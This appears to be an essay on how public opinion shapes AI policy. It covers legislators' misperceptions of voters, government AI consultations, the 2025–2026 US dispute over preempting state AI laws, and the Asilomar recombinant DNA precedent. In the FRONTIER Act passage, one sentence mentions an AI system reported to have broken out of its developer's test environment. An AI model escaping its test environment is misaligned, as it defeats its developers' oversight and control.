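For several years the parties offered few cues on AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and carried out four case studies of AI regulation that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Neither party owned the issue, so members of both could support the same bill, and they often deferred to academics. Only about 2% of invited legislators responded to the survey, but the case studies support its findings. Jacobson and colleagues think this period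 is ending, as lobbying becomes more coordinated and the parties connect AI to older disputes.

Polarisation might make it easier for voters to steer AI policy. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, the thermostat model fits issues on which the parties differ. On other issues, voters can't tell from a change of party in government where policy is heading, so they have nothing to react to. If one party became known for strict AI rules and the other for lax ones, voters would at least know how to ask for more or less regulation. But, like Cohen's students, they might stop looking at what the rules contain.

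Campaign groups can give voters cues that do not depend on party. They read the bills and complain when something looks wrong, so voters need only notice the complaint and know how far to trust the group making it. Olson's theory suggests that groups defending a widely shared interest should be rare, yet several organisations have campaigned for stricter AI rules, and the coalition that asked for the White House framework included groups from the left and the right. Wealthy donors can solve the free-rider problem by paying for everyone else, as Public First's supporters did, but they then have a large say in what the group asks for.

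## Whom policymakers hear from

A politician who wants to represent the public can fail because she is wrong about what people want, even if no lobbyist or donor influences her. This mistake seems to be common.

### How politicians misjudge their districts

For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 survey responses from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Across nine issues, they asked the politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with a particular policy. They compared the answers with large public surveys that used the same or similar wording. The main public survey covered 56,200 Americans.

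Even a survey of that size reaches only a few people in each district, so the researchers made the comparison in two ways. They averaged opinion across all the districts whose politicians had replied and compared it with the politicians' average estimate. They also used a statistical model to predict opinion by age, race, education and gender, then weighted the predictions by how many people of each kind lived in a district. The two methods gave very similar results.

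| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Let police question anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Abolish all federal welfare programmes | 9% | 32% |

On all nine issues, politicians on average thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Both parties made this error, but Republicans' errors were larger. On background checks, Republicans underestimated support by 42 points and Democrats by 32.

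In districts where both parties' candidates replied, the Republicans gave more conservative estimates of voters' opinions than the Democrats did. They could not both be right about the same voters, so polling error alone cannot explain the gap between the politicians' estimates and the polls. Broockman and Skovron found errors about as large when they looked only at politicians who won their elections, and when they counted only constituents who had voted.

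Politicians in districts with more support for a policy usually gave higher estimates of that support, so their perceptions varied with public opinion but did not match it. Because most of the errors were in the same direction, they would not cancel out across a legislature.

None of the nine issues concerned AI. But suppose a legislator underestimated support for AI oversight by 18 points, the average error on assault rifles. If 65% of her constituents wanted the government to review new models, she would estimate support at 47% and might vote against the review, believing that she was representing them.

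### Who gets in touch

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were generalising from the people who contacted them. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives, and especially likely if the member was also a Republican. In districts with Republican members, Republicans made up 50% of the people but 62% of those who got in touch. In districts with Democratic members, the figures were 36% and 40%.

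This fits the pattern of errors quite well, since Republican politicians had more skewed contacts than Democratic politicians and also more skewed perceptions. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as other people to have contacted an official about gun policy, and the largest error was on background checks. In surveys from 1980 to 1992, Republicans were not consistently more likely to contact Congress, and older studies of politicians' perceptions did not find the same conservative bias.

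The evidence is indirect because the figures on contact come from members of Congress, while the errors were made by state politicians. Nobody could therefore check whether the politicians with the most one-sided correspondence made the worst estimates. Broockman and Skovron call this part of their argument tentative.

For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (2023), Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. On average across the issues, 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. On immigration, however, German and Canadian politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. Outside the United States, right-wing politicians did not consistently make larger errors than left-wing ones.

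Pilet and colleagues also asked citizens whether they had contacted a politician in the past year. People with conservative views were mostly no more likely to have done so than people with liberal views, except on pensions. So contact may help explain the American errors, but it can hardly be the main cause of the bias everywhere. They suggest several other possible causes, including information from business groups, which would matter a good deal for AI.

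Some of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, had 788 Canadian municipal politicians place their average constituent on a left-right scale. The politicians put that person 0.67 points too far to the right, more than the gap between Canadian men and women (0.5 points). They also distributed 20 tokens along the scale, each representing 5% of local residents. The average of these distributions was only 0.19 points too far to the right. Much of the improvement seems to have come from thinking harder, because politicians who did the token exercise first gave more accurate answers to the ordinary question afterwards.

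Politicians may therefore understand their voters better at work than when answering a quick survey. They also tended to place their first tokens near their own position on the scale, perhaps because the constituents who agreed with them came to mind first.

Unelected officials seem to make this mistake too, and they decide much of AI policy. Alexander Furnas found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all thought public opinion was closer to their own than it was, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024). This differs from a general conservative bias, since a liberal official would tend to overestimate how liberal the public is. A White House adviser who thinks AI rules are unnecessary might likewise assume that most voters agree.

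These mistakes are easier to correct than a conflict of interest. Broockman and Skovron describe an experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, who gave legislators information about opinion in their districts. The legislators then voted with their constituents more often. Most of the politicians in Broockman and Skovron's 2014 survey had conducted no polls, though those who had conducted more were not significantly more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

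Policymakers' misperception of public opinion is a more plausible explanation for some AI policies than for others. By the summer of 2026, several national polls had found large majorities in favour of more regulation, so a federal official who thought the public wanted less would have had to ignore them. A state legislator voting on a rule for hiring software probably has no poll of her district on the subject and has to guess what her constituents want.

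### What officials think and know about AI

If officials assume that voters agree with them, the officials' own views matter. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, one in 2022 before ChatGPT came out and one in 2023 after it, each with about 500 respondents.

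Support for government regulation of AI among officials rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

Across both surveys, 80% of the officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use were safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects and disagreed more about what the government should do.

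In 2023, then, a local official who assumed that voters shared her views on AI regulation would have been right about the direction most of them favoured. But these results are more than three years old, and local officials do not write the rules for frontier models. They do have some indirect influence. Hatz and colleagues mention, for example, that Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law.

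Just over half of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Many of them would apparently have shared most Americans' doubts about regulators' grasp of new technologies, which weakens the case for letting officials act as trustees. Some officials may have seen no reason to learn, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. The disputes over data centres since then suggest that this forecast was poor.

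In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was arrested after a facial recognition error. Others provided expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the think tank. All six invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

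Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, at least as much as expert information did. Messages about ethics and social effects drew as much engagement as messages about the economy and competition with China.

The experiment measured clicks, which show interest rather than persuasion. It did not test whether any legislator changed her mind or vote, though Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as just as persuasive as the facts. The results suggest that a campaign group with one good story can get a legislator's attention about as easily as a group with a careful report. This helps people whose harm makes a good story, as Williams's did, but not job applicants who have no story to tell because they don't know that a program rejected them.

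Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, perhaps because they had more to learn. But legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions engaged much less.

Members of Congress can choose their witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, lists witnesses including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of several smaller AI firms and the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two scientists well known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. So the specialists who testify do not all come from industry. But even excellent scientists have no special knowledge of how much delay voters would accept for the sake of safety.

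### Three consultations

Consultations are supposed to let anyone give the government their views. The three that Aaronson and Moreno compared differed in the number of replies and in other ways.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Responsible AI | A plan for ethical AI |
| Dates | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
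| Comments | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of published comments | Academics, 58% |

That is roughly one comment for every million Americans, 700,000 Colombians and 52,000 Australians.

Colombia gave people the least chance to take part. The science ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed.

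The American agency gave people more time but made responding harder. Its notice contained background, definitions and nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Officials publicised the call mainly through the government's official journal and speeches at Washington think tanks, which few Americans follow.

Australia made the most effort to consult the public. Its government published a discussion paper, held a virtual town hall with 345 participants, and ran 11 smaller round-table meetings. During the consultation, an official inquiry published its report on "Robodebt", a scheme in which the government used automated calculations to demand money unlawfully from welfare recipients. Australians may therefore have been unusually ready to comment on what happens when governments rely on computers. Even so, the consultation papers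 were written for readers with some familiarity with AI governance.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, and their case is strongest for Colombia. The ministry told them it had analysed the comments carefully and added relevant ones to the plan. But it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no indication of what had changed.

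Their conclusion about the United States needs more qualification. They describe the respondents as insiders, yet 241 of the 326 comments came from individuals and only 39 from firms and trade associations. These individuals may not be typical citizens, though. The 81 anonymous commenters strongly favoured open AI systems, and those who gave their occupations included an artist and a systems engineer. The respondents look more like enthusiasts than lobbyists or a cross-section of the public.

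A fair criticism of the agency's final report, published in July 2024, is that it did not show how the comments had influenced it. But the agency did recommend against restricting downloadable models for the time being, which was broadly what the anonymous commenters wanted. Without an explanation, nobody outside the agency can tell whether officials listened to them or reached the same view for other reasons.

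Australia's government did explain how it would respond to public comments. In January 2024, it published an interim response that summarised people's concerns and set out what it planned to do about them. It answered points from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and one anonymous individual, among others. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, which worked until that September. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that the comments influenced this decision, but they still do not class Australia as responsive because, in their view, no government really changed its policies. That is a demanding standard. A temporary committee is a modest result, but Australia did not simply ignore the public, because it explained its response to the comments.

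It is also unclear how far a government should change its policy because of a few hundred comments. Suppose that 60% of citizens want stricter AI rules and 40% do not, but opponents are three times as likely to comment. For every 60 comments in favour of stricter rules, there will be 120 against, so two-thirds of the comments will oppose what most citizens want. More publicity would not help if the additional comments split the same way. An official could still learn a lot from the comments, such as that a proposed test has a flaw nobody in government had noticed, but could not tell from them what most people think.

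Many people also doubt that commenting is worth the trouble. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD study in which an average of only 32% of citizens across member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Such doubt could discourage the people who have no professional reason to take part.

### Ten thousand comments

In early 2025, the Trump administration held a much larger consultation on its planned AI Action Plan. The White House (2025) said it had sought the views of "interested public parties", such as academia, industry groups, private companies, and state, local and tribal governments. The list did not mention ordinary citizens, but they also submitted comments. The think tank IFP counted 10,068 submissions and used AI to turn their recommendations into a searchable database, so the number of comments is no longer a good reason for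 not reading them.

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, then compared it with the comments, focusing on 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. More than 9,000 others came from individuals.

The plan supported several things that organisations had often asked for: AI education and retraining, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It went further on data centres than the commenters had suggested, with faster permits and fewer environmental rules.

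The plan left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. It also emphasised fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had made a priority. Under the plan, agencies were to consider limiting some AI funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective.

The plan reflected individuals' concerns less than those of organisations. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the individuals were worried that AI companies were infringing copyright when training their models, but the plan did not mention copyright. In his speech announcing the plan, President Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

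The comparison does not show that the administration listened to organisations and ignored citizens. The administration already wanted to build data centres and might have included them even if nobody had commented. Many organisations were also disappointed, since privacy and safeguards were among their most frequent requests. The individuals who commented were not a random sample of Americans. People who write or draw for a living had an obvious reason to comment, and a representative survey might have found that most people cared more about jobs or fraud.

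On copyright, however, the president seems to have known what commenters wanted and disagreed with them. Thousands of people had complained about a specific harm through the official channel. The White House published their comments three months before it published the plan, and the president discussed the issue in public.

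## The American dispute over state AI laws, 2025–2026

As with copyright, the Trump administration had good evidence of what the public wanted on federal preemption of state AI laws and chose something else. The preemption dispute lasted longer. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Republican leaders tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Pollsters asked Americans about the idea at nearly every stage, so policy can be compared with expressed preferences step by step.

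### The moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, writes that the moratorium would have overridden every state law aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied to AI.

The moratorium was a short provision in a huge tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. Republicans who disliked the moratorium could not reject it without defeating most of the president's economic programme. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what members thought about state AI laws, and even weaker evidence of what they thought voters wanted.

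In a separate vote, senators removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 to 1. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* had found that June that Americans opposed it by three to one. The institute, a conservative think tank, had publicly warned against preemption, but the Senate vote suggests that its survey was roughly accurate. The Senate margin probably overstates senators' opposition, because those who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for it when it was about to lose. Even so, legislators had a clear choice on an AI issue and took the popular side.

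### The defence bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers had renewed the effort by November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was interested in adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress is under strong pressure to pass.

The polling firm YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies then asked voters whether a military spending bill should include a provision "that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Of those polled, 57% opposed it, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%. Among Trump voters, 43% opposed it, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure, although the institute announced majorities against the measure "across parties".

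The question gave people reasons to say no that had little to do with AI. Some voters dislike unrelated provisions in military bills, and "block" sounds worse than "replace with a national standard". The question also left out the main argument for preemption, that state laws may conflict. The 57% therefore probably overstates opposition to preemption itself, though a later survey by the institute, with different wording, pointed in the same direction. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

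After Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, the president issued an executive order in December. He told the head of the White House science office and David Sacks, an AI investor who was then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. A leaked draft had also directed the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to challenge state AI laws. The president cannot repeal a state law alone, so the order could only work through lawsuits (such as the one against Colorado's law that the Justice Department joined), pressure on the states or a later act of Congress.

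The polls from that month do not measure opinion on the order directly. Fox News found that only 11% of voters thought the president should regulate AI, and about as many thought nobody should. ScheerPost (2025) reported a survey of Democrats and independents in which 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to work to block the Republican policy. Republicans' answers would have been more informative, since their party was promoting it.

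### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption have better arguments than one might expect from these polls. A company usually sells the same AI model throughout the country. If 20 states each require a slightly different safety report, it must write 20 reports about one model without necessarily making anyone safer. This can be hardest for small firms. A briefing from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gives the example of a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law has no size threshold, so start-ups and volunteers who release free models must comply along with the largest AI companies.

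There is also a democratic argument for preemption. If a developer changes its model everywhere to satisfy California, people in Texas must live with a decision by legislators they cannot vote out, whereas Congress represents both states. This argument is much weaker when Congress has made no rule of its own, because Californians then lose the protection they voted for and Texans gain no say over what replaces it.

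The argument about national competition is that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Toscano and Stone showed voters a statement by Sacks, without naming him, that the country should help its companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". More voters agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%). Fewer might have agreed if they had been told that the red tape included their own state's laws.

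Some polls also show support for federal leadership. In February and March 2026, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead on regulating AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. The question did not cover whether a federal lead should stop states from adding their own rules. Americans have long been used to having both federal and state rules, for example on minimum wages.

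In the same survey, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. A person can easily hold both views, since she may want Washington to write the rules and be annoyed that it hasn't. A moratorium with no federal rules would deny her state laws in the meantime without giving her the national standard she wants.

### From a moratorium to a trade

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework early in 2026, as the executive order had required. In it, the administration asked Congress to replace state laws it considered too burdensome with a single national approach. The framework was separate from the unpublished agreement on testing frontier models that August.

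States kept legislating. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had just passed its own frontier-model bill when two House members proposed a compromise. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its terms, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), differed from the moratorium in almost every respect.

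| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Laws aimed specifically at AI | Laws aimed specifically at developing AI models |
| State laws on the use of AI | Blocked | Allowed |
| Federal rules in return | Essentially none | Safety duties for the largest developers |

The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft's sponsors said they would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The text did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting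 it.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum, and that states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. LawAI also opposed the draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

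Public opinion was closer to LawAI's position than to either extreme. A week after the draft appeared, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, polled likely voters on what states should be allowed to do.

| Preferred arrangement | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Let states regulate until Congress passes federal legislation | 50% | 54% | 47% |
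| Let states set their own rules indefinitely | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% |

The institute adds the two middle rows and correctly reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first two rows instead gives 66% who might accept an end to state rules once federal ones exist. The moratorium would have satisfied only the 16%. A federal law with real requirements could satisfy up to two-thirds of voters, but probably fewer, because someone who wants states to act "until" Congress does might still reject a particular federal law as too weak. The question also did not specify how much state law a federal law should override.

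Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill would set national standards for independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

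The revised bill also overrode less state law. Nat Purser, policy director of the AI auditing group AVERI, attributed this to feedback on the earlier draft, in comments published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the bill preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

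### What the midterms tested

Dissatisfaction with federal AI policy remained high before the elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or not seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. These figures appear in 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. About a third of Republicans faulted the administration, while 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats wanted stricter AI rules. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said the same of illegal immigration.

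None of this means that voters cared about AI more than immigration when they chose a candidate.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to Associated Press counts cited by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Trahan (2026), whose own bill was at stake, argued soon afterwards in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victories at least partly to Democrats' use of anxiety about AI.

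Others thought AI played a smaller part in the midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton put high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first, and saw anger at the administration's closeness to technology companies as another strong theme.

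The more modest view seems right, because prices, a war and AI all counted against the same party, so their effects on the election cannot be separated. Voters also did not have a clear choice between the parties on AI. The Associated Press reported that few Americans in the October AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Annenberg had asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share giving that answer in any of the eight areas.

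The ballot measures on data centres were a clearer test of whether AI influences votes, because people could answer a question about AI without choosing a party. Voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they were asked. So AI can influence votes when it affects people's own towns, but no state held a comparable vote on preemption.

Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect of preemption on voting with an experiment. They told each respondent that a candidate from one party had taken one of three positions, such as supporting limits on state AI laws, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral about preemption, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were much more willing to turn against a candidate who supported it. Toscano and Stone advise some scepticism about such answers. People who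 have just answered a series of questions about AI may well think it matters more than they will on election day.

A lopsided poll can have little effect on a politician's election result if few voters act on it. Suppose one in 50 voters on each side of the YouGov question would change their vote because of a candidate's position on preemption. A candidate who backed it would lose 1.14% of voters (a fiftieth of the 57% against) and gain 0.38% (a fiftieth of the 19% in favour). Because each switch moves a vote from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift against the candidate by about 1.5 percentage points. That would matter in a close seat, but most seats are not close.

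On the day after the election, Hashim thought that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives in the new Congress, which meets in January. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump keeps his veto. To override it with those numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

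Hashim expected a bill early in 2027 that would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act and override fewer state laws, and thought the president might sign it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hoped the threat of a veto would produce lighter rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) considered a federal standard possible but did not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

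### Divergence and responsiveness

Whether policy diverged from expressed preferences depends on which branch of government and which question one looks at.

| Step | Result | Compared with expressed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| House passes the moratorium | Senate removes it | House diverged, Senate agreed with the majority |
| Leaders try to use the defence bill | Congress leaves preemption out | Attempt diverged, result agreed |
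| President signs the executive order | In force, but unable to repeal state laws | Probably diverged |
| Obernolte and Trahan offer a compromise, then narrow it | Not passed before the midterms | Moved towards majority opinion |
| Congress passes no national AI safety law | States continue to legislate | Diverged from demand for more regulation |

Congress twice rejected the measure that most Americans opposed, which counts against the view that AI companies and their allies simply get what they want. Between 2025 and 2026, the main proposal in the House also moved from banning state laws outright towards replacing some of them with federal safety rules, the direction poll respondents favoured. It is hard to say whether the polls caused this, because Obernolte needed Democratic partners for a compromise, and those who persuaded him and Trahan to narrow it were mostly specialists and campaign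 groups.

The executive order looks like the clearest case of divergence. The evidence makes this only probable, because no poll from December asked a neutral question about what the order did. A voter who wanted a national standard could have supported asking Congress for one while disliking the attack on state laws.

Congress passed nothing, which left state laws in place, as most people wanted, but also left the country without the stricter federal rules that most people wanted. Someone who asked only about preemption would therefore find that policy matched public opinion, while someone who asked whether the government was doing enough would find a large gap.

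### Why the gaps lasted

Public ignorance of AI does not explain much of this. Voters aged 18 to 34, whom the Institute for Family Studies describes as the age group most familiar with AI, opposed preemption by 61% to 22%, somewhat more strongly than voters as a whole. People can be familiar with AI without understanding constitutional law, but if unfamiliarity with AI had caused the opposition, one would expect it to be weaker among these younger voters. The president also had evidence of what voters thought, because the polls were public before he signed his order, though a better-informed electorate might have been angrier about it.

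Ignorance of what Congress was doing better explains the first step, when the House passed the moratorium inside a bill that even some of its supporters had not read closely. The moratorium lost badly once it had its own vote. If more people had known about it in May, the House might have dropped it, but the final policy would have been the same because the Senate removed it within weeks.

Low salience helps explain why preemption survived as a proposal despite being unpopular. Politicians risk little by supporting a policy that 57% of voters oppose if hardly any of those voters will punish them for it. But low salience does not give anyone a reason to push for preemption, especially after two defeats.

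Industry pressure would explain the repeated attempts well. Companies had much more to gain from a single light standard than any one voter had to lose, and they kept asking for it. Shortly after the executive order, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published nine proposals for a federal AI law, and its founders helped fund the super PAC network that campaigns for one national standard. The adviser whom the president asked to draft a framework was also an AI investor. This does not prove capture, since the administration may simply have agreed with the companies, and Congress refused them twice.

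President Trump has given another reason, the fear of losing to China, but the public gives it less weight than he does. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. In a Gallup survey, 85% recognised global competition over advanced AI, yet only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as fast as possible if that meant sacrificing safety and data security rules. About 80% preferred to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. Most people apparently know about the competition and still want safeguards, so telling them more about it might not change their minds.

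The president could have information about China that voters lack, and voters who had it might hold preferences closer to his. But rivalry with China is an argument against strict rules in general. A strict federal law would slow American companies as much as a strict state law, and mild state laws might hardly slow them at all. The rivalry supports preemption only if conflicts between state laws are costly or Congress will be more lenient than the states.

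Congressional deadlock best explains the missing safety law. In May 2026, 77% of voters in a Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Congress had still passed no law regulating AI at the time of the October poll.

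The dispute over preemption probably made this deadlock worse. Many Republicans would accept federal safety rules only if those rules replaced state laws, while many Democrats and safety groups wanted federal rules without preemption. Each side could block the other, and the June draft was an attempt to trade federal safety rules for preemption. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many voters would consider such a trade if the federal rules were strong enough. But none of these polls described the trade and asked people how much state protection they would give up for federal rules.

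## Genetic technologies: policy made before and after public debate

We can learn something about how public understanding affects policy from older technologies, since nobody can rerun the dispute over state AI laws with voters who understand AI better. Governments made rules for some of these technologies before most citizens had heard of them, and for others only after long public discussion. Genetic engineering provides three cases: the first gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s, genetically modified (GM) food, and a fertility treatment that Britain legalised in 2015. We can compare them by who decided, what the public knew, when anyone asked for its views, and how well the policy lasted.

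### Scientists at Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. When biologists learned to put it into bacteria in the early 1970s, some of them worried about creating a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on the experiments they considered most dangerous, and scientists everywhere observed it.

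The following February, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The wider public could only read the journalists' reports.

The scientists decided to let most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. At the highest, researchers had to work behind air locks and shower before leaving. The statement advised against a few experiments for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly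 dangerous germs. Standards would start strict and change as people learned more. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

Regulators relaxed the rules as knowledge grew. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that they knew of no documented harm to public health from the technology. They had helped to organise the meeting and had reputations to defend, but millions of experiments without a known disaster are good evidence of safety.

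The meeting's agenda is harder to defend. The organisers left out ethics, law and biological weapons. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore called the potential for biological warfare very serious and then ruled it out of the discussion, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). One working group wanted the final statement to urge a treaty against altering microbes for military use, but the organisers omitted this. Berg and Singer reply that they had little time and that most applications were still speculative. That is a reasonable excuse for not discussing gene therapy, which was years away, but a weaker one for not discussing weapons, because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop them with recombinant DNA. Mentioning weapons in the statement would hardly have stopped the programme,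 but it would have told officials who relied on the scientists' advice about what may have been the technology's worst use.

The meeting's main critics were also absent. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the attendees an open letter calling for public participation. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most people had read it and thrown it away.

Berg (2004) argues in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists won the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves, even though this hindered their own work. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the Asilomar meeting's fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation may have won the public's acquiescence in the short run but eventually led to distrust. Distrust emerged in Cambridge, Massachusetts, within 18 months of the meeting.

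### The Cambridge review board

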